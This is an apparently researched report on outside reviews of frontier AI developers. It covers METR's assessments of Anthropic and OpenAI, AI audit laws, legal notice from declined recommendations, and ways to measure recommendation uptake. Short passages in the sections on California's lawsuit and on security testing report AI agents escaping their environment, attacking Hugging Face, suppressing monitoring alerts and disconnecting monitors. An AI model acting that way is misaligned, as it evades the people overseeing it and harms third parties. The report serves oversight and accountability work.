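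Anthropic revised its next report, on Claude Opus 4.6, while METR was reviewing it. METR received one version dated 11 February 2026 and another on 3 March. METR (2026) published a review of each, with an appendix on how the two reviews differed. METR expected the public version to resemble the March text and promised to update its review if any other changes affected its opinions.

Publishing both reviews makes the developer's response easier to follow, because readers can see what METR thought before and after the revision. OpenAI had asked METR to remove a similar comparison. METR's commitment also gave Anthropic a reason to make its planned changes, since METR could publicly correct a review that no longer matched the report.

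In May 2026 METR reviewed the section on automated research and development in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR agreed with the conclusion but considered the evidence inadequate.

Most of METR's criticism concerned a staff survey about using the model. METR considered the sample too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor. Its own earlier research had also found that people answer such surveys unreliably. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters more in a small sample.

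METR also thought the argument overlooked the important possibility that AI could add to the danger by greatly speeding up AI research before it could do all of that research by itself. METR recommended a larger survey with better framing and more detailed answer options. It also asked Anthropic to report other kinds of evidence, especially indicators that would give earlier warning of progress.

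METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

METR's criticism revealed little about whether Opus 4.6 itself was dangerous. It mattered because Anthropic was going to make the same kind of argument about stronger models, and a weak method could give the wrong answer for those models even if it happened to be right about Opus 4.6.

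Anthropic planned to revise its Risk Report, and METR updated its review to account for the planned changes. METR's updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The revisions may have corrected particular errors, but they did not resolve this main objection.

### The reviews of October and November

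Anthropic published another risk report in August 2026, and METR reviewed two sections of it separately. According to METR's *Updates*, a review of the section on misalignment in high-stakes settings appeared on 20 October. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Mowshowitz wrote on thezvi that, in this review, METR had questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

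METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed on 5 November. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had said in August that it did not believe they had.

In May, METR warned that research could accelerate well before AI fully automated it. By November, METR believed this was happening and said Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

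In informal Slack polls, employees using the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because employees had put little effort into them and because one person's productivity is not the same as the whole company's speed.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had given METR much better evidence than a survey, including test scores for unreleased models, figures on how it trains its models, and interviews with staff. This fits the May recommendation to use more kinds of evidence, but may not have been a response to it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, says the company began the process with METR earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating.

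METR has repeatedly accepted that the risk is low while criticising how Anthropic argued for it. These positions are consistent, but together they make the criticism easier for Anthropic to set aside, because news reports naturally emphasise the reassuring part.

### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

METR examined the acceleration in a separate assessment at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. It used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. Since October 2025, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast on this index as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

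Based on all the evidence, METR estimated that the current pace of progress was about twice the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, which are easy to mark right or wrong, and progress on other tasks may have been slower.

If Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, comparing recent progress with that period would overstate the acceleration. METR may instead have underestimated it, because some growth rates had recently increased further and AI may soon take over more of the research.

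METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration. Its best guess was that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration, but it was very unsure of the figure. Staff said that AI mostly helped human researchers and rarely made important contributions on its own. METR saw no serious bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

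Anthropic had already published an estimated acceleration of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, and one of 1.7 times in its documentation for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released, so no outsider could have calculated it from public information.

The result also seems to have surprised METR, whose team had not expected a substantial acceleration, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* on thezvi. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The surprise counts somewhat in METR's favour, since reviewers who change their minds are less likely to have simply found what they were looking for.

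### Anthropic's redactions

Few people can check METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its general conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions, and list the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. METR also acknowledges in the assessment that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to combine it.

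The redactions matter more because the evidence did not point clearly one way. Where experts could reasonably disagree, outsiders need to see the evidence to judge whether METR weighed it sensibly. METR said the public would have to rely on its judgement much more than was ideal.

McCandlish, who is also Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, defended the redactions on the day METR published, in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder for others to check. But he said the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them might show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He thought the company had made the right choice, though it was still assessing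 the pros and cons.

His point about other developers is good. If a particular research method has doubled Anthropic's pace, a report describing it could help every competitor adopt it. A reviewer worried about dangerously fast progress should not want that.

However, Anthropic also had a strong commercial reason to hide the same details and was about to sell shares to the public. An outsider cannot tell which passages it removed for safety and which for profit. But the company let METR publish an uncomfortable main finding, which suggests that it was not simply suppressing bad news.

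Anthropic could address much of this problem without publishing the evidence. It could show the full report in confidence to a second group of experts with no ties to METR, who could then say publicly whether they agreed with METR's reading. Mowshowitz goes further, endorsing the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. He thinks lawmakers should read the unredacted report.

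### Whether Anthropic crossed its threshold

Anthropic has set a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to produce two years of progress in one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by that point the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

After METR's report, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that this "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed already, citing her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy. In its review, METR was more cautious about July's models, saying only that they had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold, apparently the same one.

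METR's figures are consistent with the threshold being met or not met. The threshold concerns AI's effect on the pace of research, and METR attributed only about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. If Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, AI alone would raise the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, which is less than double. At the top of METR's interval, the same calculation gives about 2.4 times. The review also concerned models from July, while the assessment measured the pace in October.

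*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) uses the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale to trace how the company changed its position within days. In an amended version, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. When it released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, it said that it did not think the model had met the threshold, but that it was uncertain. The next day it amended the prospectus again to say that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build.

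As Zinner points out, the two November statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's general direction. Relying on expected models also resembles METR's advice in May to use leading indicators. But Anthropic's determination doesn't settle whether its August report was wrong about the models it had in July. The timing of an early warning is important because a company that recognises a threshold late has less time to prepare for what comes after it.

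It is unclear how much METR influenced the decision. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, so Anthropic may have been moving towards the same view anyway. Misleading investors in a prospectus also carries legal risk, which would have given Anthropic's lawyers a reason to insist on caution. If they did, investors held Anthropic to account more effectively than the general public did, even though METR had given the public much of the evidence.

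### Promises to respond

In his statement, McCandlish promised a report "in the coming weeks" covering Anthropic's own analysis of its speed, its position under the Responsible Scaling Policy, and new steps on safety and security. The amended prospectus addressed Anthropic's position under the policy, and Amodei announced some new steps in an essay published on 30 November. As of December 2026, it is unclear whether the promised analysis has appeared.

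In the essay, Amodei said Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment work. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable, though it may use the model for safety work during that time. The 14-day wait at least addresses METR's concern about AI speeding up AI research.

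Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders cannot verify either step, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date and the company itself decides which research counts as safety work. The blog also notes that Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus on 26 October, ten days before METR published its findings on acceleration. The delay is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic was responding to METR, although the company may have known by then what METR was finding.

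The objection about verification is fair for the general public but probably too strong for METR. Its embedded staff might well be able to check when training started and whether researchers kept to the 14 days. Their findings would be better evidence than another announcement by Anthropic.

Nathan Calvin complains that Anthropic used version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy to abandon its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not provide enough assurance about risk. Amodei says the company needed the flexibility. Without those commitments, a reviewer who finds Anthropic's evidence inadequate, as METR did in May, can no longer point to a promise to stop.

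Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can request an external review of a risk report. The trust had not requested one for the August report when Mowshowitz wrote *Anthropic Risk Report* on thezvi, and he thought it should at least do so next time. Such a request would give METR or another reviewer someone inside Anthropic to report to besides the executives who wrote the risk report, although the trust's power to request a review does not oblige anyone to respond to it.

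In his statement, McCandlish discussed the acceleration and defended the redactions, but he did not address METR's finding about the July models. OpenAI's appendix on gpt-oss has gaps, but it is more useful in this respect because readers can see which recommendations the company refused and dispute its reasons.

The most useful answer to a security test is to fix the vulnerabilities it finds, and the reviewer can check the fixes by trying the same attacks again. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring of AI agents, and METR reported several new vulnerabilities in March 2026. In October METR reported more vulnerabilities from its test of OpenAI's monitoring. METR may do a second assessment at OpenAI, on monitoring, which would be a good opportunity to repeat those attacks.

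The table sets out the main exchanges, including METR's finding on the threshold, which was not a recommendation.

| Recommendation or finding | Developer's reply | Reasons published | Evidence of implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check that ProtocolQA gives reliable results | OpenAI adopted it | Not needed | Corrected test, with all models rerun |
| Publish clear criteria for High capability | OpenAI said it had clarified them | Cited a "holistic process" | METR classed it as partly addressed; thresholds remain private |
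| Allow several attempts on every test | OpenAI declined | Expected little further gain | Some partial experiments |
| Drop ProtocolQA from the High criteria | OpenAI declined | No other test gave the same signal | None, since OpenAI kept the test |
| Improve staff surveys | Anthropic planned revisions to its report | None known | No clear evidence; METR still gave staff polls little weight in November |
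| Report leading indicators and other evidence | Anthropic gave METR extensive internal data | Defended redactions on commercial and safety grounds | METR's published assessment, without most of the best evidence |
| July models may have crossed the early warning threshold | Anthropic said in November that it had met the threshold | Cited its rate of progress and expected models | Amended prospectus, which leaves July unsettled |

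## Laws that require AI audits and answers to them

OpenAI and Anthropic answered METR voluntarily. Legislators in Europe and the United States have written or proposed several rules that would leave developers less choice. These rules can be compared by asking whether a company must have an outside review, whether anyone must publish it, whether the company must answer the recommendations, and who is accountable for a bad review.

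### Article 37 of the Digital Services Act

The clearest duty to answer comes from the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms rather than AI developers. The Act puts extra duties on platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 37, each of these must hire an independent auditor at least once a year, at its own expense, to check whether it complies with the Act. The auditor gives an opinion on each duty, and Google lists the possible opinions as "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If an opinion is not "positive", the auditor should recommend changes and, where applicable, a timetable.

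The platform then has one month to produce an audit implementation report. Article 37(6), reprinted in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires the report to set out how the platform will carry out the recommendations. If the platform declines one, it must justify the refusal and describe any alternative measures it has taken to correct the failure.

This is a comply-or-explain rule, and a regulator reads the answers. According to Commission text carried by EU Reporter, platforms must send their audit reports to the Commission and a national authority, and must publish the reports within three months of completing the implementation report.

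A platform may remove confidential information from the public version, but the Act requires it to give regulators the complete text and explain the removals. If a similar rule had covered METR's assessment of Anthropic's acceleration, a regulator would have received the evidence that the public could not see.

In the two-week case, the developer would have had to explain why it refused the extra testing and what it had done instead, such as stopping customers from leaving the model unattended for more than an hour. But with a month to reply, it could have been selling the model for weeks before anyone read the explanation.

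### What the platforms wrote

Nineteen providers published the first round of audit reports at the end of 2024, according to the DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025). Platforms respond to the auditors' recommendations in implementation reports, which follow templates in the European Commission's rules for these audits. A platform that accepts a recommendation describes the measure it plans, any milestones and performance indicators, and when it will finish. The templates have separate fields for refusals and alternative measures. Google's second implementation report, which covers June 2024 to May 2025, includes reasons for recommendations the company will not implement.

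Some answers are neither a clear acceptance nor a clear refusal. In one entry, the social media company X (2024) wrote that it was "considering the best alternative approach to compliance", including a new contact form for EU users. It promised the measures by the second quarter of 2025 and, under the heading for results, listed links to forms in six languages.

X's promise of a date is useful because an auditor can check in the summer of 2025 whether the form exists. An answer that a company is "considering" its approach is less useful, because Article 37(6) refers to alternative measures that a platform has already taken. The one-month deadline may partly explain such answers, since a company can more easily refuse a recommendation within a month than design a replacement.

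An auditor can also withhold a fully positive opinion without recommending anything. In 2025 X received a "positive with comments" opinion on its duty to give information about out-of-court dispute settlement bodies. The auditor accepted that X had a process, but nothing had triggered it during the audit period, so the auditor could not see it working. X answered that no measures were necessary, which seems fair. Counting all opinions that are less than fully positive would therefore overstate the number of recommendations awaiting an answer.

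A platform's answers to an audit may not have been independently checked when it publishes them. In the 2025 audit report on X, the auditor states that it did not examine the company's implementation report and gives no assurance about it. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, traces the demand for outside verification to doubts about the reliability of platforms' own data. An implementation report is also a platform's own account, unverified at least until the next year's auditor looks at what the company did.

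A platform also has to answer only if the auditor finds something wrong. If a platform largely writes its own standard and makes it too easy, the auditor gives a positive opinion and makes no recommendation for the platform to answer. The DSA Observatory counts platform-defined compliance benchmarks among the more useful things the first reports disclosed. Disclosing them lets readers see when a platform has met a standard it largely wrote itself.

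The Act does less to hold auditors accountable for bad audits. It bars auditors from taking fees that depend on the result, from auditing the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and from selling that platform certain other services shortly before or after the audit. However, the platform chooses and pays the auditor, and the Act creates no body to license or disqualify auditors. A regulator that distrusts an audit can investigate the platform, but that doesn't directly punish a careless auditor.

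### Rules written for AI developers

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, which covers the most capable models, requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test each model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched for evaluators and found none suitable. The second exception could matter because few organisations can do this work.

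Signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, along with any available reports from outside evaluators. They must also state whether outsiders' input informed the decision to go ahead. The public may get only a summary, and only if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

The code therefore requires an outside evaluation but does not require the developer to reply to individual recommendations. A developer could truthfully tell the AI Office that an evaluator had informed its decision without listing what the evaluator recommended or which recommendations it rejected. The evaluator may not have recommended anything, since an evaluation can consist entirely of measurements. The code sets qualifications for evaluators but does not establish a body to discipline those who do poor work.

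Illinois has gone further in making audits compulsory. SB 315 will require developers of the most advanced models to have an outside audit every year from 2028. The second auditor will be able to check what a company did about the first auditor's recommendations, which is useful even where nobody demands a written reply. But developers now replace their models several times a year, so by the second audit a recommendation may concern a model the company no longer sells.

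California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to disclose the extent to which they involved third-party evaluators, but does not require them to involve any. The state's legislature has also considered two bills about the reviewers. One of them, SB 813, in its 2025 form, would let private organisations approved by the state certify developers. Certification would be voluntary, but a developer that wanted to keep its certificate would have a good reason to follow the certifier's advice.

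AB 1405 deals more directly with bad audits. It would make AI auditors enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits that state law requires, and would let people report them for misconduct. This resembles the accreditation that Brundage and colleagues propose. The bill would make auditors more accountable, but it would not require the companies they audit to respond to them.

Six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so a company that ignored its auditor would at most break a public promise. The board committee might help more than the promise, because it gives an auditor someone to report to above the executives who set the release date.

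### The FRONTIER Act

The most ambitious American proposal is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes requirements that vary with the developer's size and include risk-management plans, incident reports and independent audits. An independent organisation would have to judge whether a company's safety protocols were rigorous enough to keep the risk of catastrophe acceptable, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

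Under the bill, the government would license competing verification organisations and could revoke a licence if a verifier's work proved poor in practice. This addresses bad reviews more strongly than the EU's approach does, because a verifier could lose its licence even if its clients were satisfied.

The bill seems weaker on what happens after a verifier finds a problem. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed this model of verification and supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways to push companies to close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent." This suggests that, under the bill as introduced, a company could leave a known gap open for some time. Requiring the company to publish a reasoned reply would not close the gap, but the government and the public would at least know that the company had decided to leave it open.

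Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. The point about records also applies to refusals. Reasons that executives write down on the day they decline a recommendation are much more informative than reasons written after an accident, because a later investigator can compare them with what the executives knew.

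In September the bill was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and thought Congress could combine the bill with related ones for a floor vote in December. OpenAI supports the bill's independent audits but has not endorsed the whole bill.

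Passing the package could weaken some existing duties. The draft that the bill is based on would override state laws on how companies build AI models, and the override would end after three years unless Congress renewed it. The office of Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the draft, said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would come under federal control. If that happens before 2028, developers may never face the Illinois audits in their present form.

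### A declined recommendation as evidence

A recommendation can have legal effects even if nobody has to answer it. In a typical negligence case, the person suing must show that the defendant could have foreseen the harm and failed to take reasonable care to prevent it. A defendant had "notice" of a danger if it knew of the danger or had information that should have alerted it. A reviewer's report, with a date and a list of recipients, is good evidence of notice.

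Suppose that in the two-week case the released model deletes a customer's records six hours into an unattended job. The customer sues, and her lawyers obtain the report. The executives can no longer claim that nobody had thought about long tasks. In an American court, her lawyers could generally use the report to rebut that claim even if the reviewer never testified. The hearsay rule bars using an out-of-court statement to prove that what it says is true, but here the lawyers only need to prove that the executives had read the report.

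The customer could not win the case with the report alone. They would also have to show that refusing the extra tests was unreasonable and that two more weeks would probably have revealed the fault. The executives could reply that they released the model to replace an older one with a security flaw, which is a respectable reason, particularly if they wrote it down at the time.

They would be in a worse position if they had accepted the finding and given no reason for refusing the recommendation, because accepting the finding amounts to admitting that they knew about the gap.

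### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. The state claims that OpenAI engaged in unfair or misleading business practices and created a public nuisance, and knowledge of danger is central to its case. It wants a court to order changes, take away profits from the alleged misconduct and impose civil penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

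The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and chose to test them in a flawed environment. Its introduction relies mainly on OpenAI's own knowledge, not on advice from an outside reviewer. It notes that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped.

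A company that ignored warning signs knew about the danger and carried on, while one that missed them may have been monitoring its agents badly. A written recommendation would help to tell these failures apart, because a company that has replied to one can hardly say it missed the warning.

Other state officials have put more weight on earlier warnings. In an August letter to OpenAI, State attorneys general (2026) quoted a report that earlier tests had produced cases "in which monitoring systems had been disconnected." Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June over ChatGPT's alleged risks to the public, including children. In his office's announcement, Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier said the company and Altman had "ignored internal and external safety warnings." If the external warnings included specific recommendations, citing them would be close to how a declined recommendation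 was used in the two-week case.

According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit seemed to target one company for a problem that all the major AI labs had found. He told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack, and said it would keep working constructively with the attorney general's office.

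The point about other labs partly helps OpenAI, since it suggests the whole industry has yet to solve the problem. But if every major developer had identified the danger, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen it. The independent reports are better evidence of what OpenAI did after the attack than of whether it took enough care beforehand.

California disputes that OpenAI has been open. It alleges that the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). No court had ruled on these allegations when IBTimes UK reported on the suit.

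Bonta also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. The disclosure came after the July attack, so it is weak evidence of what the company knew beforehand. If a similar failure happened later, the disclosure could be used to show that OpenAI already knew of the problem. Other developers may conclude that publishing such discoveries is unwise.

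### Whether written answers make people defensive

The main objection to compulsory replies is that if a prosecutor may one day read the exchange, a developer has reason to define the review narrowly, ask for sensitive advice by telephone and let lawyers write its answers. Lawyers may have drafted X's 2024 implementation report, which the company published with the words "Legally Privileged and Confidential" on the page.

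Reviewers might also change what they write. One who fears losing access could soften "Do not release the model" to "Consider whether further testing would be beneficial". Another might recommend forty precautions to avoid being accused of failing to warn. The developer would then have to respond to all forty recommendations with little idea which ones mattered.

The European audits offer some weak evidence on this. KPMG (2026), which itself audits some platforms, compared the first two years of opinions and found that the share of positive ones rose from 72 to 79 per cent, while the share of negative ones fell from 11 to 6 per cent. This could be because platforms improved or because auditors became gentler. But auditors still withheld a fully positive opinion in about a fifth of cases in the second year, so the duty to answer has not stopped them from criticising their clients.

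The problem raised by the objection also begins with the report, before any reply. Executives who have read the reviewer's warning have notice of the danger whether or not they answer. A duty to reply puts their reasons on record, which helps them if they had a good reason to decline the recommendation. A company could avoid the evidence more completely by never commissioning a review, unless the law required one.

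Legislators could also limit how people use the documents. In the United States, people suing for damages after a transport accident cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's final accident report as evidence, although they can use its investigators' factual reports. A similar rule for AI would let reviewers and developers write candidly, but it would make it harder for the customer who lost her records to prove that the executives had read the warning. The EU's approach to confidential material seems a better compromise for AI audits. Regulators read the full exchange, and the public gets a version with justified removals.

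## Counting accepted and implemented recommendations

The uptake rate is the percentage of a reviewer's recommendations that decision-makers implement. If a reviewer makes 20 recommendations and decision-makers implement 15, the rate is 75 per cent.

Anyone counting accepted and implemented recommendations must first decide whether half-finished work counts, how long to wait before counting, whether a trivial recommendation counts as much as a vital one, and who certifies that the work is complete. These choices can change the result more than anything the decision-maker does.

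### A hospital with ten recommendations

Suppose a reviewer makes ten recommendations to a hospital. Seven are minor, such as correcting a form or relabelling a cupboard. Three are major, including one to employ enough nurses at night. The hospital carries out all the minor recommendations and none of the major ones, so its uptake rate is 70 per cent.

If each major recommendation has a weight of five and each minor one a weight of one, the major recommendations are worth 15 points and the minor ones 7, for a total of 22. The hospital has earned 7 of the 22 points, or 32 per cent.

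The weight of five is a judgement, and others might choose differently. If each major recommendation is weighted *w*, the rate is 7 / (7 + 3*w*). A weight of two gives 54 per cent and a weight of ten gives 19 per cent. Anyone who publishes a weighted rate should therefore publish the weights too.

Partial implementation widens the range further. Suppose the hospital gets halfway through each of the three major recommendations. If the reviewer gives half credit for this, the unweighted rate rises to 85 per cent and the weighted rate to 66 per cent. If the reviewer gives no credit for unfinished work, the rates stay at 70 and 32 per cent. The hospital could therefore report 85 per cent and its critics 32 per cent for the same work, and both figures would be accurate.

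### The Government Accountability Office

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress and recommends improvements, mostly to the agencies that run them. It uses the share of its recommendations that are implemented as a measure of its own performance. According to GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025*, agencies had implemented 77 per cent of the recommendations from fiscal year 2020 by the end of fiscal year 2025 (September 2025), against a target of 80 per cent.

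GAO counts a recommendation only if the agency has implemented it fully. GAO's staff must verify the agency's report, for instance by interviewing officials or obtaining documents, and a senior executive and a quality assurance office then review the claim. This is much better than relying on the agency's report alone, but GAO has an interest in the result because every completed recommendation improves its score.

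Until 2025, GAO gave agencies four years to implement recommendations instead of five. The rate for fiscal 2024 was 70 per cent. On GAO's definition, the 2024 and 2025 rates both cover the recommendations from 2020, four years before 2024 and five years before 2025. The difference between the rates therefore doesn't show that agencies became more responsive, because they had another year to work on the same recommendations. A four-year rate for 2025 would have covered the recommendations from 2021, and could have been higher or lower than 70 per cent.

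GAO had a reasonable case for counting a fifth year. It says that the problems it examines have become more complex and often involve several agencies. Its past data also showed that agencies usually implemented about another four per cent of recommendations in the fifth year. The gain was seven percentage points for the 2020 batch, and GAO's meetings with officials to find out what was delaying them may have helped. GAO kept its target at 80 per cent, although the extra year makes that easier to reach.

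Whether a recommendation counts as implemented can depend on the deadline. In September 2020, GAO recommended that the Federal Emergency Management Agency's guide to disaster grants explain where and how to report suspected fraud. The agency released an updated guide in January 2025, which was too late for the four-year count but in time for the five-year one.

Some recommendations take longer to implement than any sensible deadline would allow. GAO recommended in October 2014 that the White House budget office include tax breaks in its inventory of federal programmes, and the office did so in January 2025. GAO lists this among the benefits of its work for 2025, but a four-year or five-year implementation rate would count the recommendation as not implemented.

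GAO counts partial implementation in some of its other figures. GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* covers 2,148 recommendations to agencies and Congress about duplicated or overlapping programmes. By March 2026 the recipients had fully addressed 1,538 of them, or about 72 per cent, and partly addressed another 124, bringing the total to 77 per cent. The main rate for 2025 was also 77 per cent, but the two are not comparable, because the main rate excludes partial work and is measured after the same length of time for every recommendation.

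### Priority recommendations

GAO's main rate counts every recommendation equally. The recommendation about the disaster agency's guide counts as much as a 2021 recommendation that the Small Business Administration properly plan its oversight of pandemic loans, to which GAO attributes $16.6 billion in savings from rejected applications. However, GAO marks some unfinished recommendations as priorities and writes to agency heads about them.

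The Department of Veterans Affairs is similar to the invented hospital. TechTarget's *GAO* (2026) reports that the department's implementation rate was 88 per cent, well above the government average. Yet in the year to May 2026 it implemented only two of its 29 priority recommendations, which concerned matters such as electronic health records and the quality and safety of care.

NASA's overall rate was lower, at 72 per cent. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Cites NASA Inaction on 2025 Priority Recommendations* (2026) reports that GAO had flagged three priority recommendations for NASA in August 2025, on programme costs, cyber security and contracting. A year later NASA had addressed none of them, and the list had grown to four.

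Comparing the department's 88 per cent directly with its two out of 29 would be unfair. GAO chooses priority recommendations from unimplemented ones, so the list leaves out every important recommendation that an agency carried out promptly. The priority figure also covers a single year, whereas agencies have five years to improve the main rate. A fair weighted rate would require someone to judge each recommendation's importance on the day GAO made it.

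Later changes to the list of recommendations can also distort the implementation rate. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges ODNI Action on Personnel Vetting, Intelligence Challenges* (2026), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence implemented one of the 14 priority recommendations that GAO had identified in May 2025, or 7 per cent. GAO then removed the priority label from eight others and added a new recommendation, leaving six. If the eight were excluded from the original 14, the rate would be one out of six, or 17 per cent, although the office had done no more work. GAO may well have had good reasons for the change, since priorities shift as circumstances do.

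### Reviewers who grade the replies

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates American transport accidents but cannot order anyone to act on its recommendations. It assigns each recommendation a status based on the recipient's formal replies. While a recommendation is open, the board classes the response as acceptable or unacceptable. An acceptable response may be only a plan that would satisfy the board if carried out. When the board closes the recommendation, it records whether the action taken was acceptable.

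This system is more informative than a plain yes or no. The board can record an "acceptable alternate action" when a recipient solves the problem in a way the board had not suggested. A rate like GAO's might leave out such a solution if staff read the recommendation too literally. The board can also close a recommendation as unacceptable when the recipient refuses and further argument seems pointless, which separates refusals from items that are merely late.

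For years the board has reported an overall acceptance rate of more than 80 per cent. That figure depends heavily on whether it includes open recommendations, since some of the hardest ones stay open for decades. The board began pressing railways around 1970 to install equipment that automatically stops a train when its driver makes a mistake. Congress required it in 2008, after a collision in California killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing it at the end of 2020. A five-year rate would have counted the recommendation as a failure ten times, and a rate based only on closed recommendations would have left it out for most of that time.

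Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions about what people may post on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta created the board and funds it through a trust. Meta must follow the board's rulings on individual posts. It can decline the board's policy recommendations but must respond to them publicly within 60 days.

Meta and the board separately track what happens to each recommendation. Meta may report that it has implemented a recommendation, or that the recommendation describes work it already does. The board asks for published evidence. If there is none, it records the implementation as reported by Meta but not demonstrated. Another category covers recommendations that Meta declined, omitted or reframed. Reframing means that Meta answered a different, usually easier recommendation than the one the board made.

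If the developer in the two-week case had reported running the extra tests but had not published the results, its claim would count as unproven under the Oversight Board's method. This rule is sensible for outsiders, but it may undercount changes to internal systems that a company cannot safely describe in public. An embedded evaluator could check such changes without requiring the company to publish them.

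| Reviewer | What counts as success | Time allowed | Who certifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Accountability Office | Full implementation | Five years (four until 2025) | Its own staff, after checking evidence |
| National Transportation Safety Board | Action the board finds acceptable, including alternatives | No single period | The board |
| Oversight Board | Implementation shown by published information, with partial work listed separately | No single period; first reply due in 60 days | The board, which may reject Meta's account |

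All three reviewers judge completion themselves, whereas AI developers often report their own progress. Small differences in the count matter when there are few recommendations. In the gpt-oss review, OpenAI's count and METR's differ by one, which moves the rate from 53 per cent to 47.

### The case for judging reviewers by uptake

Taxpayers and donors pay for reviews to get improvements, and a recommendation that nobody carries out usually improves very little. FedManager's *GAO* (2026) reports GAO's estimate that raising the annual implementation rate for recommendations by ten percentage points could add billions of dollars in financial benefits in a typical year.

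Reviewers also have some control over uptake. They can address a recommendation to someone with the authority to act on it, specify what should change, and check that the recipient can afford it. GAO asks its staff to do all three. A reviewer who tells an official with no staff or budget to "improve the safety culture" has done part of the job badly, and a low uptake rate may be the first sign of this.

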